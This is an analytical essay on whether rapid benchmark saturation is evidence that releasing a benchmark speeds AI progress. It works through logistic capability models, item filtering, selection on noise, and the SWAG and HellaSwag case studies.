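# Does fast benchmark saturation show that releasing a benchmark speeds AI progress, or only how its difficulty was chosen?

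## Why a fast rise on a benchmark is hard to interpret

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to compare AI models. Each question or task is called an item, and a model's score is usually the percentage of items it gets right. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the basic method as splitting the data into a training set and a test set, letting developers use the training set however they like, and ranking their competing models on the test set. Many benchmarks for today's language models have only a test set.

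When builders publish a benchmark, they normally report how existing models do on it, and the best of these results is the launch score. Newer models then score higher. A benchmark is saturated when the most capable models of the day (the frontier) all score so close to the highest attainable score that the benchmark no longer tells them apart. The highest attainable score may be somewhat below 100%, since answer keys contain mistakes. This definition is rough, and surveys of many benchmarks need a more precise, statistical one. Most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025).

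The usual example is GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tasks from 2018. Its builders thought that solving it was beyond the methods of the time, but it saturated within a year. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) reports that by 2021 models had also overtaken humans on the leaderboard of SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor.

### From a fast rise to a release effect

One possible explanation for such a fast rise is that releasing the benchmark sped up progress. On this account, developers had no shared measure of the skill and no particular reason to work on it until publication gave them a target. They then worked on the skill, and scores rose quickly. A release effect is extra progress on the measured ability caused by the benchmark's publication.

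Many people who work on evaluation think that releasing a benchmark speeds up progress. Wolfe, in *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark*, writes that good benchmarks have both measured and accelerated progress throughout the history of AI research. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, say that benchmarks influence the direction of research and that record results on established ones bring wide recognition. If a good score brings users, money and attention, developers have a strong reason to train for it.

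But even if releasing a benchmark can speed progress, it doesn't follow that a fast rise in scores is evidence that it did. A release effect is the difference between the progress that took place and the progress that would have taken place without the release. A score curve shows only the progress that took place, and it usually starts at publication, so it doesn't even show how fast models were improving before the release.

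### The "Plotting Progress in AI" charts

Many people know fast saturation from a chart in the Dynabench paper, which showed how long models took to reach human performance on popular benchmarks. In 2023 Douwe Kiela and three co-authors published updated charts on the blog of the company Contextual AI, under the title *Plotting Progress in AI*.

The authors rescaled every result so that different benchmarks would fit on one axis. They took the best baseline in the benchmark's own paper and put it at −1, put human performance at 0, and placed each later result X at

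(X − human) / |starting point − human|.

Suppose the best model at launch scored 40% and humans scored 90%. A later model that scores 65% has closed half the gap and is plotted at −0.5, and one that scores 90% is plotted at 0. On these charts, "saturating" therefore means matching the human score. This differs from saturation as defined above, because a benchmark can still distinguish between models that all beat the human score.

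The rescaling affects how fast progress looks on the charts. Every line starts at −1, whether the launch score was 5% or 80%, and reaches zero at human performance. If humans score 90%, a benchmark that launched at 5% needs a gain of 85 points to reach zero and one that launched at 80% needs a gain of 10, but the two climbs look equally tall. The starting point also depends on which models the builders happened to test.

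The authors' conclusions are mostly about benchmarks. They think the ability to gauge AI has never been worse, and they blame static test sets. They say the quick saturation of GLUE and SuperGLUE led the field to build much harder benchmarks. Around the same time, researchers began to test models with few or no worked examples, and the performance curves became slightly less steep. Even so, by 2023 models had more or less solved HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference once considered very challenging. BIG-Bench Hard, a set of hard language-model tasks, was still somewhat difficult for them. Across old and new benchmarks, the authors find that the time from a benchmark's introduction to its solution is still far shorter than in earlier decades.

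Contextual AI's post does not use the saturation curves to estimate how much publishing a benchmark contributed to progress. It does describe benchmarks as helpful, because the community builds new ones from the failures of current models and so pushes capabilities forward. But building benchmarks from those failures could also produce steep curves even if publishing them did not speed up progress.

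### The frontier as a common cause

If models are already improving, a benchmark set slightly above their current ability can be saturated quickly even if its release does nothing to speed progress. Suppose the high jumpers at an athletics club all improve by a few centimetres a year, and whenever somebody clears the bar, the coach raises it to slightly above the club record. Somebody clears each new height within a season or so. Raising the bar might make people jump higher, but the dates alone are weak evidence of this, because they would look much the same if it didn't.

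The frontier affects a benchmark roughly as the club record affects the bar. It influences when the benchmark comes out. *Dynatask* (2022), a paper on tools for building benchmarks, describes a cycle in which researchers create a new benchmark once models do very well on the accepted one. The frontier also influences how hard the benchmark is, because builders look at what current models cannot do. Finally, it influences how soon models solve the benchmark, because that depends on how far the frontier has to move and how fast it was already moving (the next section gives a formula). We should therefore expect scores to rise steeply soon after release even if no developer ever changed a training run because of the benchmark.

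General improvement in AI can raise scores on tasks that were meant to be hard. A speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI Benchmarks Doomed* (2026) points to the recent jump in ability when coding agents, which write and run software on their own, started to work well. Some tasks that benchmark builders had included as hard ones became doable.

ProgramBench tests whether models can produce whole programs. Every frontier model scored 0% when the benchmark came out in 2026. In an interview published by Snorkel AI and recorded the week after the release, the host remarks that a GPT model had just scored above zero. A week is hardly enough time for a developer to notice a benchmark, train against it and ship the result, but it is enough to try an existing model or improve the prompt. This was only the first gain above zero, so it is little evidence about later gains.

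### A hard subject, discarded items, and adoption

Difficulty selection means choosing a benchmark's tasks or items based on what current models fail. Builders can pick a hard subject or choose hard items one by one. Researchers in the field also select when they decide which benchmarks to use.

*Choosing a hard subject* is the mildest way to make a benchmark difficult, because it does not require anyone to throw out the questions that a particular model got right. *SciCode* consists of 80 main coding problems, divided into 338 smaller ones, which scientists in 16 sub-fields drew from real research. OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model tested, solved 7.7% in the most realistic setting. SWE-bench similarly uses real bug reports and requests from software projects. In May 2024 its top entry stood at 12.5% and the runner-up at 3.8% (Konwinski 2024, *AI Benchmarks Should Be Like Unit Tests*).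 A low launch score on such a benchmark can fairly reflect how models do on the subject, but the subject may still be one that frontier models were about to handle.

*Discarding the items that models solve* goes further. The programmer who blogs as ezyang (2025) describes adding a task to a personal benchmark only if a top model failed it. The blogger also leaves out problems that are far too hard, so the remaining tasks are just beyond what the best models can do. The blogger doesn't mind if the benchmark saturates, since that means the models have become more useful.

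A model may fail an item through bad luck, and another model of equal ability may get it right. Shashwat Goel gives an extreme case in *What does your benchmark actually measure?* (2026). A builder tests a frontier model, keeps only the 30% of items it got wrong, and launches the benchmark with that model scoring 0%. If models' errors were unrelated to one another, a new model that was no better overall would score about 70% on average. Goel adds that errors are related and that many of the discarded items may have been easier, so 70% is not a forecast. Still, if chance played any part in the failures, scores can grow faster than ability.

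Other researchers also select among benchmarks by choosing which ones to adopt. Of the 3,765 benchmarks in Ott and colleagues' data, only 1,935, about half, had results from three or more dates. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as all the rest combined. The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics* observes that the most used benchmarks are the most likely to attract further use.

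A benchmark needs a history of results before anyone can draw a curve. There is little to report if top models get nearly everything right on the first day. Developers may also stop using a benchmark if every top model scores zero for years, because they can't tell whether they are improving. The benchmarks in between get used, and their scores move. The evidence for this last kind of selection is patchier than for the other two. Wei's *Successful language model evals* says that people stopped using GLUE and SuperGLUE because it had become hard to show big gains, which supports the claim about benchmarks that are too easy. Evidence about benchmarks that are too hard is more difficult to find. The figures from Ott and colleagues show that use is concentrated, but not why. A neglected benchmark may be dull, or its results may be missing from the database.

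### Aiming for a low launch score

Benchmark builders say openly that they want current models to fail. *AutoBencher* (2024), a paper on generating test sets automatically, explicitly lists low accuracy by existing models among its requirements. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) recommend that frontier models start with scores between 0.1% and 10%, and they consider a benchmark already dead if the top model starts at 80%.

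They draw on a 2024 post by Ofir Press, one of the creators of SWE-bench, on how to build good benchmarks for language models. Press's advice is more extreme than their range. In *State of Benchmarks*, Chen quotes him as telling builders to "think of benchmarks that would have systems achieving -200% at launch". No model can score −200%, but the figure conveys that the questions should be so hard that models could become three times better and still score zero.

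In a later post, Press (2026) gives another reason to want low initial scores, arguing that scores near 0% show that models have not memorised the answers, even when the tasks come from public data. The speaker at Epoch AI recalls that it used to be almost too easy to make a benchmark that started at zero, and says that it now takes some cleverness.

The two pieces of advice have opposite effects on how quickly scores rise. A benchmark that starts at 5% already contains items within reach, and more may be close. One with Press's margin would stay at zero for some time, even as models improved. So designing a benchmark for a low launch score does not ensure a fast rise. Scores on *ZeroBench*, a set of 100 visual puzzles that its makers filtered for difficulty, rose slowly. After a year the best result was 19% when a model needed one correct answer in five attempts, and 6% when all five had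 to be correct. Fast rises are most likely when the items are just beyond what current models can do, or when the filter kept many items that models had missed only by bad luck.

### How much is left of the inference

An observation supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a benchmark is set just beyond the reach of current models, at a time when models are improving anyway. To use invented numbers, it might have a 90% chance of a fast rise if releasing it speeds progress and an 80% chance if not. Someone who started out 50% confident in a release effect should then be only about 53% confident after seeing a fast rise. A fast rise is stronger evidence when the two probabilities differ more, as they do when the builders selected less for that level of difficulty or when scores rose faster than the general trend would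 produce.

None of this is evidence against release effects. Selection and a release effect can operate together, and the same design choice may contribute to both. Konwinski, for example, wants benchmarks on which the best models do miserably by design, because he expects the failures to focus research on the areas where improvement is most valuable. A release effect could even be large when scores rise slowly, if nobody would otherwise have worked on the problem. Selection doesn't make the gains unreal either. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) points out that saturation of a well-made benchmark may reflect genuine mastery of the task.

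To measure how much a benchmark's release sped up progress, we would need to know how progress would have gone without it, which we cannot observe. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason why the influence of evaluation on developers is so hard to study, and uses a simulation instead. The simulated developers learn from published scores where to invest. Because the researchers built that response into the model, its results cannot show how strongly real developers respond, and the paper offers the simulation as a source of hypotheses. For a real benchmark, a more modest first step is to work out how steep a rise the choice of difficulty could produce if its release had no effect.

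## How item selection alone can make scores rise fast

To work that out, we need a rule that links a model's capability to its score. Ho and colleagues, researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, use a simple one. They give each AI model a single number for its capability, C, and each benchmark a number for its difficulty, D, on the same scale. The predicted score is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

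Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A model far below that level scores close to 0%, and one far above it scores close to 100%.

The remaining number, α, is the benchmark's slope, or how steeply the score rises with capability. The slope is steep when the items are of similar difficulty, because a model that can solve some of them needs only a little more capability to solve nearly all. It is shallow when the items range from easy to very hard. On a benchmark with a slope of 4, a model whose capability is half a unit below the benchmark's difficulty scores 12%, and a model half a unit above it scores 88%. With a slope of 1, the same two models score 38% and 62%.

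Ho and colleagues estimated all these numbers together from 1,324 scores covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The units have no natural meaning, so they set the scale by giving WinoGrande, a 2019 test of commonsense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. They didn't use dates in the estimates, but when they plotted the best models by release date, capability rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

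Giving each AI model a single capability number is crude. Claude models did better on software tasks than their overall capability predicted, and Gemini models did better than predicted on a benchmark that goes beyond text. The S-shape isn't established either, since a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the scores about equally well. But these simplifications are good enough for estimating rough times.

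### The time between two scores

Suppose a benchmark launches with a best score of s₀, and we want to know how long the frontier will take to reach s₁. Undoing the logistic function gives

logit(s) = α(C − D), where logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s)).

Subtracting this equation at launch from the same equation at the later date removes D. What remains is the capability the frontier must gain, (logit s₁ − logit s₀) / α. If the frontier gains g units a year, the time in years is

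t = (logit s₁ − logit s₀) / (αg).

Difficulty no longer appears in the formula because the launch score already reflects it. For a climb from 5% to 90%, the logits are −2.94 and 2.20, so the numerator is their difference, 5.14. The table shows how long that climb takes under two assumed slopes and three growth rates. The middle rate is the overall trend, and the other two are the rates before and after a break in that trend in 2024.

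| Frontier growth per year | Slope 4 | Slope 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.352 | 3.7 years | 1.8 years |
| 0.55 | 2.3 years | 1.2 years |
| 0.689 | 1.9 years | 0.9 years |

These figures assume that releasing the benchmark has no effect on AI progress. Frontier capability improves at a constant rate, and the score still rises from near zero to near 100% in one to four years.

The score rises slowly at first, then quickly. With a slope of 4 and growth of 0.55, going from 5% to 20% takes about eight and a half months. The next 60 points take only fifteen months, and at the midpoint the score is rising by 55 points a year. Someone watching the chart might well think the surge came from developers starting to take the benchmark seriously. If the score starts at 1% instead of 5%, the slow part lasts another nine months.

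Fitted slopes for real benchmarks can differ by more than the factor of two between 4 and 8. Epoch AI now runs a revised version of the model as the Epoch Capabilities Index, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives two examples of fitted slopes: 0.08 per index point for WeirdML, where models write machine-learning code in a few attempts, and 0.21 for the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

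Those two reference models were 0.84 units apart on the older scale, so one old unit equals roughly 24 index points. In old units, the slopes are about 1.9 for WeirdML and 5 for ARC-AGI. A slope of 4 is ordinary because it falls between them, while 8 is steeper than both and represents a fast case. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has gained 14 index points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that rate, scores would take 4.6 years to rise from 5% to 90% on WeirdML and 1.7 years on ARC-AGI.

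However, a fitted slope can reflect more than the spread of the items. If developers had trained for ARC-AGI specifically, its scores would have risen faster than the models' general capability, and the fitted slope would have been steeper. Using a fitted slope in the formula can therefore count a release effect as an effect of item selection.

### The pace of the frontier

The time to saturation also depends on g, which has increased. Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to frontier capability over time and estimated that growth sped up in April 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. A benchmark released in 2025 could therefore saturate in about half the time it would have taken at the 2023 growth rate, even if no developer responded to its release.

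The pace rose by a factor of 1.95 at the break, just short of the factor of 2 that the researchers had set as their threshold for an acceleration. They also tested their method on artificial data. It usually detected a doubling of pace within two or three months, but it also found an acceleration in an average of 38% of the tests where the pace had not changed. That false-positive rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. The researchers recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study.

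Later work makes the 2024 change more believable. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several trend lines on four measures of progress and found strong evidence of a speed-up on three of them. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models described the data best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and developers can train on the results. A single value of g may therefore be badly wrong for a benchmark in another field.

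The growth rate may also be out of date. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the index in November 2026, higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted. If growth has sped up again, all the times in the table are too long by the same factor. The rates are equally doubtful for earlier years. Ho and colleagues have few scores from before 2023, and including them lowers the overall trend to 0.42 units a year.

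A method that combines many benchmarks had a false-alarm rate of 38%, and judging the pace of progress from a few saturation curves is harder still. Ho and colleagues warn that even several benchmarks saturating in quick succession can mislead, because an observer doesn't know how steep each one is or how their difficulties compare. Three steep benchmarks of similar difficulty will saturate within months of one another as frontier models pass their level, even if progress is no faster than before.

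The value of g, 0.55, comes from benchmark scores over a period when developers were using benchmarks throughout, so it already includes any general speedup that having benchmarks gives AI research. The formula excludes only the extra effect of releasing one particular benchmark.

Ho and colleagues looked for signs that developers had targeted particular benchmarks. Among benchmarks from 2024 onwards, they compared nine on which a major developer had published a score with ten on which none had. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the first group, which the researchers estimate is equivalent to about two months of progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps of similar size, so the difference could be due to chance. The comparison tests the effect of releasing a benchmark only very indirectly, since the other ten benchmarks were public too.

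### What discarding solved items does to the curve

So far the builder has only chosen a difficulty level. Discarding the items that a model solves changes the benchmark in another way, which is easiest to see if luck doesn't affect the model's answers.

In a hypothetical example, a benchmark builder starts with 1,000 items whose difficulties are spread evenly over a range of 2 capability units. A model solves an item whenever its capability exceeds the item's difficulty. Today's best model is at the middle of that range, so it solves 500 items. The builder uses it as the filtering model and publishes only the 500 items it failed, so its score at launch is 0%.

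Frontier models now need one more unit of capability to solve every item, which takes 1.8 years at 0.55 units a year. In that time, their score on the published items goes from 0% to 100%, while their score on the original, unfiltered 1,000 items goes from 50% to 100%. The published score rises twice as fast because each newly solved item adds twice as much to it.

More generally, suppose a builder discards a share d of the items and later models can still solve all of those. A model that scores U on the full set then scores

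(U − d) / (1 − d)

on what remains, and each point gained on the full set becomes 1 / (1 − d) points. If the filtering model solved 80% of the original items, the multiplier is 5. An improvement from 80% to 90% on the full set, which hardly anyone would remark on, appears as a jump from 0% to 50%.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, provide real figures to compare with this. One of their benchmarks asks multiple-choice questions about everyday life in Taiwan. They began with 2,665 questions, tested seven models, and kept the 1,696 that at least one of the seven got wrong. That removed 36% of the questions, so the multiplier is 1.57. Mistral-Large-675B scored 83.9% on the full set and 74.6% on the filtered one, while Llama-3.3-70B scored 66.2% and 46.9%. The gap between them grew from 17.7 points to 27.7, as the multiplier predicts. (It has to for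 these seven, which by definition solved every discarded question.)

The researchers fixed the group of seven on 24 August 2026, when its best score was 74.6%. By 14 October, 22 of the 108 models on the public leaderboard had beaten that score, and the top model scored 91.6%. If the top model can answer all the discarded questions, it would score about 95% on the full set, and its lead over Mistral would be 11 points, compared with 17 on the filtered version.

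The seven models used for filtering all had publicly downloadable weights, and the leading closed models were not among them. Those closed models may have been able to score some of the 17 points on the first day, which would help explain why the rise took only seven weeks. Scores can easily rise this quickly when a benchmark is filtered against models behind the frontier.

A filter's effect on scores also depends on how many questions it removes. In another trial, Huang and colleagues found that deleting the questions every model had answered correctly moved top scores by only 0.6 to 3.0%, because there were few such questions.

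### Uneven difficulty

Real items are rarely spread evenly across the range of difficulty. If hard items are scarcer than moderately hard ones, most of the items left after filtering will be only slightly too hard for the model used as the filter.

In another example with 1,000 items, models already solve 500. Of the rest, 300 need up to half a unit more capability, 150 need up to one unit, and 50 need up to one and a half. With the solved items filtered out, the score rises from 0% to 60% in the first eleven months, to 90% in the next eleven, and then to 100%. It rises fastest right after release, when people would be most tempted to credit the release itself. On the full set, the same models go from 50% to 80%, then 95%, then 100%.

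In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) treat a model's benchmark score as its average chance of solving an item, where that chance depends on the item's difficulty. The score therefore depends on how difficult the chosen items are as well as on how good the model is. It rises a lot when the model improves at a difficulty where many items cluster, but may not rise at all when the model improves at a difficulty where there are no items. The researchers prove that rerunning the benchmark any number of times won't reliably reveal that second kind of improvement.

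The researchers examined 25 popular benchmarks in mathematics, coding, science and other fields. For most of these, they ran 12 models of very different strength on every item and estimated each item's difficulty from which models failed it and how capable those models were. They then rescaled the difficulty estimates within each benchmark so that the easiest item was 0 and the hardest was 1.

On 10 of the 25 benchmarks, spacing the items evenly would require moving them by an average of at least a tenth of the range. Eight benchmarks had a gap at least a tenth of the range wide. On nine, the five widest gaps together covered at least 30% of the range, and on AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, they covered half. Small benchmarks are bound to have gaps, but even HumanEval, with 164 programming problems, had one covering about a sixth of its range.

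On such benchmarks, scores can stay flat and then jump even when models improve steadily, so a jump doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up at that point.

Sun and colleagues did not study whether filtering caused the unevenness. Their figures also don't give the slope of each benchmark, because each range runs from a benchmark's own easiest item to its own hardest, and that distance may vary widely between benchmarks. The difficulty estimates seem fairly stable. When the researchers left out any one of the 12 models, the new estimates correlated with the old at 0.97 or more on average for every benchmark they checked.

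### Selecting on noise

In the examples so far, a model either can or cannot solve an item, which leaves out the bad luck in Goel's extreme case. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model's results vary between attempts. Sun and colleagues therefore ran some items up to 32 times per model.

Suppose a benchmark builder starts with 1,000 items. A model solves 600 of them half the time and never solves the other 400, so it averages 30%. The builder runs the model once and drops the 300 or so items it solves. That leaves the 400 it never solves and about 300 that it solves half the time but missed on this run. The model's score on these 700 or so items is 0%, because the builder removed every item it got right.

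On a second run, the same model solves about 150 of the 300 coin-flip items, or 21% of the benchmark, because failing an item the first time doesn't change its chance of solving it the second time. If the launch paper reports 0% and somebody reruns the model a month later, the chart will show a 21-point gain even though the model hasn't changed.

The builder can reduce the problem by keeping only items that the model fails three times in a row. An item the model gets right half the time has a one in eight chance of being kept, so about 75 of the 600 such items remain.

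| Rule for keeping an item | Items left | Coin-flip items among them | Score used for filtering | Score on a fresh run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 1,000 | 600 | – | 30% |
| One failure | 700 | 300 | 0% | 21% |
| Three failures in a row | 475 | 75 | 0% | 8% |

The last column shows the fair launch score, which a benchmark builder can get by running the filtering model again on the final items.

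The top model on a leaderboard is usually there partly because it was lucky, so its score overstates its ability. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) measured this on 14 benchmarks by splitting each one at random, picking the winner on one half and scoring it again on the other. The winner's two scores differed by 2.38 percentage points on average. Filtering a benchmark to keep the items a model got wrong has the opposite effect. Some of those wrong answers were bad luck, so the model's score rises on a fresh test.

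Rerunning the filtering model corrects for luck but not for that model's particular weaknesses. The model may fail an item every time because of a gap in its training that other, equally able models don't share. In that case, even if it has failed the item three times in a row, the next developer's model will score higher without being better overall.

*OpenTWBench* allows a rough estimate of how much a model gains from not being used in the filtering. The benchmark discarded the questions that all seven filtering models solved. Qwen3.8-27B, which was not one of the seven, scored 72.0% on the full set and 59.0% on the filtered set, which implies that it missed about 5% of the discarded questions. If it had solved them all and still scored 72.0% overall, its filtered score would have been 56%, so its advantage was about 3 points. I expect this advantage to be larger where one model did all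 the filtering, since *OpenTWBench* kept a question if any of the seven failed it.

The gap was much wider in a test of legal multiple-choice questions. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a filter meant to remove items that a model could answer from the answer options alone. The researchers filtered until Claude Haiku 4.5 got only 20.4% right this way. GPT-5.6, which they had not used in the filtering, got 51.5% right on the same items. The 31-point gap arose partly because GPT-5.6 is the stronger model and partly because it doesn't share Haiku's particular weaknesses. Haiku's low score was therefore a poor guide to whether another model could answer the items without seeing the question.

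### Why filtering can postpone saturation

It would be easy to conclude that filtering makes benchmarks saturate sooner. In fact it tends to do the opposite.

In the logistic model, if filtering raises a benchmark's difficulty by δ without changing its slope, every score requires δ more capability. A frontier that advances g units a year therefore reaches each score δ/g years later. For example, if the best model scores 40% on a benchmark with a slope of 4 and the frontier advances 0.55 units a year, the top score reaches 90% in 1.2 years. Filtering the items until the launch score is 5% raises the difficulty by 0.63 units, and the top score then takes 2.3 years to reach 90%. It rises 85 points instead of 50, but the benchmark saturates more than a year later.

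Discarding the easy items also narrows the range of difficulty, which should make the slope steeper and reduce the delay. If the slope goes from 4 to 6, the filtered benchmark reaches 90% in 1.6 years. Its score climbs faster than the unfiltered benchmark's, at an average of 55 points a year against 42, but still reaches 90% later.

Even if scores don't follow a logistic curve, the filtered benchmark can't reach 90% before the full set does, as long as later models score at least as well on the discarded items as on the remaining ones. A model's score on the full set is a weighted average of its scores on those two groups, so its score on the remaining items can't be higher than its score on the full set.

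The same holds for selection on noise, even though it produces an immediate gain. If a later model always solves the 600 coin-flip items and still fails the 400 impossible ones, it scores 60% on the full set but 43% on the 700 items left after the single-attempt filter.

Filtering can explain why a score rose so far after release, and often why it rose so steeply, but not by itself why models solved the benchmark so soon. That could happen only if the original items were fairly close to what the best models could already do, or if the best models improved quickly, whether or not the benchmark contributed to that improvement.

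Wrong answer keys can delay saturation further or, if the threshold is a fixed score, prevent it. When the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly gets no credit, so the item looks unsolved and the filter keeps it. Errors that were rare in the original set therefore become more common in the published one.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged 6 of 165 items, about 4%, in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, as probably having wrong answer keys. If 40 of a benchmark's 1,000 items have wrong keys and a filter removes 700 correctly keyed items that a model solved, those 40 make up 13% of the remaining 300. A model then can't score above 87% unless some of its wrong answers happen to match the wrong keys.

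A ceiling like that also slows the approach to high scores. With a slope of 4 and growth of 0.55, the frontier would go from 5% to 80% in 2.0 years without a ceiling, but would take 2.4 years if the curve levels off at 87%. With that ceiling, it would never reach the 90% mark used in the table of times.

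## How SWAG and HellaSwag were filtered and then solved

SWAG (2018) and HellaSwag (2019) are multiple-choice tests of everyday inference. Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built both. Models caught up with the human score on SWAG within months. The pair is a good first check of the arithmetic because the builders described their filter in detail and, for HellaSwag, tried several filters of different strength.

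### SWAG's filter

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) contains 113,000 questions about what happens next in a video. Each question gives one caption and the first words of the next, and the model chooses among four endings. The right ending normally comes from the real next caption. In one question, a woman takes a seat at a piano on stage. The right ending has her nervously putting her fingers on the keys, and a wrong one has her sitting on a bench while her sister plays with a doll.

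Good wrong endings are harder to come by. People who write wrong answers fall into habits of length and wording, which researchers call annotation artifacts, and a model can learn to spot these without understanding the question. The builders therefore had a language model write the wrong endings, and used adversarial filtering to pick the ones that were hardest to tell from real captions. The procedure works as follows:

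1. For each context, the language model writes 1,023 different endings. Nine of them serve as the current wrong answers.
2. The builders split the questions at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
3. They train a classifier on the 80% to tell real endings from generated ones.
4. On the other 20%, they look for easy wrong endings, meaning those that the classifier rates below the real one. They swap two of these per question for unused endings that the classifier rates as more plausible.
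5. They draw a new random split, train the classifier again, and repeat until its accuracy stops falling.

Because the split changes every time, each question is repeatedly considered for replacement, and the classifier only scores questions it did not train on. The filter therefore targets patterns that carry over from one question to another.

The classifier combined four small models that used only stylistic clues, such as the ending's length, its predictability to a language model, the words it contained, and the order of its common words and parts of speech. Filtering lowered the classifier's accuracy from about 60% to close to the 25% expected from guessing. Filtering against only the model that used length and predictability did little to lower the combined accuracy, which fell substantially only after the builders added the other three.

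Finally, crowd workers checked each question by choosing the best and second-best endings from the real one and five generated ones, and marking any gibberish. The builders kept the question if the real ending came first or second, which happened 73.7% of the time. They threw out generated endings that a worker had marked as best or as gibberish.

This filter differs from the examples in the previous section in two ways. It replaces wrong answers instead of discarding questions, so the multiplier 1 / (1 − d) does not apply. The filtering model was also much weaker than the best models of the time. The best model that the builders tested at launch was ESIM+ELMo, a network for comparing sentences that used ELMo to represent each word according to its context. The builders did not use it for filtering. It scored 59.2%, and five crowd workers voting together scored 88%.

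After filtering, a model that saw only the endings still got about 43% right. The SWAG paper warned that subtle artifacts probably remained, since the filter checked only style. But it took the large gap between models and humans as a sign that solving SWAG would require more than picking up on these artifacts.

### How models solved SWAG

The gap closed about two months later, in October 2018, when Google released BERT, a language model that had learned to fill in missing words in books and Wikipedia. Developers could fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on examples of a particular task. *BERT* (2018), the paper that introduced the model, reports that the larger version, BERT-Large, scored 86.3% on SWAG. That is within the margin of error of the human score of 88%. The margin is about six points either way because the human score comes from only 100 questions.

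There is little sign that Google built BERT for SWAG. SWAG was one of 11 tasks in the BERT paper, and the larger version of the model raised the average on the GLUE suite by 7 points over the previous best. The researchers used other tests when they compared versions of BERT to see which design choices mattered. The only part of the model specific to SWAG was a single list of numbers for scoring the endings.

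Much of the rise did not depend on BERT either. The BERT paper reports a score of 78.0% for GPT, an earlier OpenAI model, so GPT accounts for 19 of the 27 points between ESIM+ELMo and BERT-Large. When OpenAI announced GPT, it listed results on 13 datasets, which did not include SWAG. On two other tests of everyday reasoning, ROCStories and COPA, GPT beat the previous best by 9 and 7 points. The simplest explanation is that a new kind of model was improving scores on many language tests, and SWAG happened to come out just as it arrived.

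This does not mean that BERT had acquired human-level common sense. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, took SWAG apart to see how BERT had solved it. They trained and tested BERT-Large on versions of SWAG with something missing:

| What BERT-Large saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The full question | 86.7% |
| The endings without the context | 74.8% |
| The endings without the context, with their words in random order | 60.4% |

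Even in the last condition, BERT beat the 59% that ESIM+ELMo had reached with the context and word order intact. A person who saw only the jumbled words of each ending could not work out what happens next in the video, so BERT must mostly have been learning what machine-written endings look like.

To test whether a stronger filter would remove the clues that SWAG's style classifier had missed, the researchers repeated the filtering with BERT-Large, choosing from endings written by SWAG's original language model. BERT's accuracy stalled at about 75%. When GPT wrote the endings, accuracy fell below 30%. A filter can only choose among the endings it is given, and nearly all of the older model's endings apparently contained clues that BERT could detect.

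This helps explain why scores rose so steeply. If many questions share a flaw, a model that learns to detect it can solve them all at about the same time.

SWAG's release did contribute to BERT's score by supplying 73,000 training questions. BERT passed ESIM+ELMo after training on only 64 of them, but it needed more than 16,000 to get close to the human score. By the definition used here, this is a release effect only if the training also improved the ability SWAG was meant to measure, and it seems to have done so only slightly. After training on SWAG, BERT-Large scored 34.6% on HellaSwag overall and 28%, barely better than guessing, on the questions from a source SWAG had not used.

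*CODAH* (2019), another test from that spring, supports the same conclusion. People wrote its questions to fool models. BERT scored 69.5% on them after training on both SWAG and CODAH, while humans scored 95.3%. However, BERT's low score is partly due to the questions being chosen for difficulty, so CODAH overstates how far behind BERT was on everyday inference.

### Building HellaSwag against BERT

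HellaSwag, released in May 2019, has the same format as SWAG but used stronger models at both stages. GPT wrote the wrong endings, and BERT-Large filtered them. Some of the 70,000 questions come from video captions, as in SWAG. For the rest, the task is to choose the text that follows a short passage from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles.

For the WikiHow questions, the builders tried endings of one, two and three sentences. Before filtering, BERT-Large scored between 70% and 90% at all three lengths. After filtering, it scored about 35% with one-sentence endings, 40% with two and 50% with three. Longer endings gave GPT more chances to make a mistake that BERT could detect, but they also made the questions easier for people. The builders chose two sentences. At that length, humans found GPT's endings mostly nonsensical, but BERT could not reliably identify them.

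These starting scores show how BERT did on an unfiltered version of the benchmark. If the WikiHow questions had been released with randomly chosen GPT endings, the top score at launch would have been 70% to 90%, and few people would have considered them difficult.

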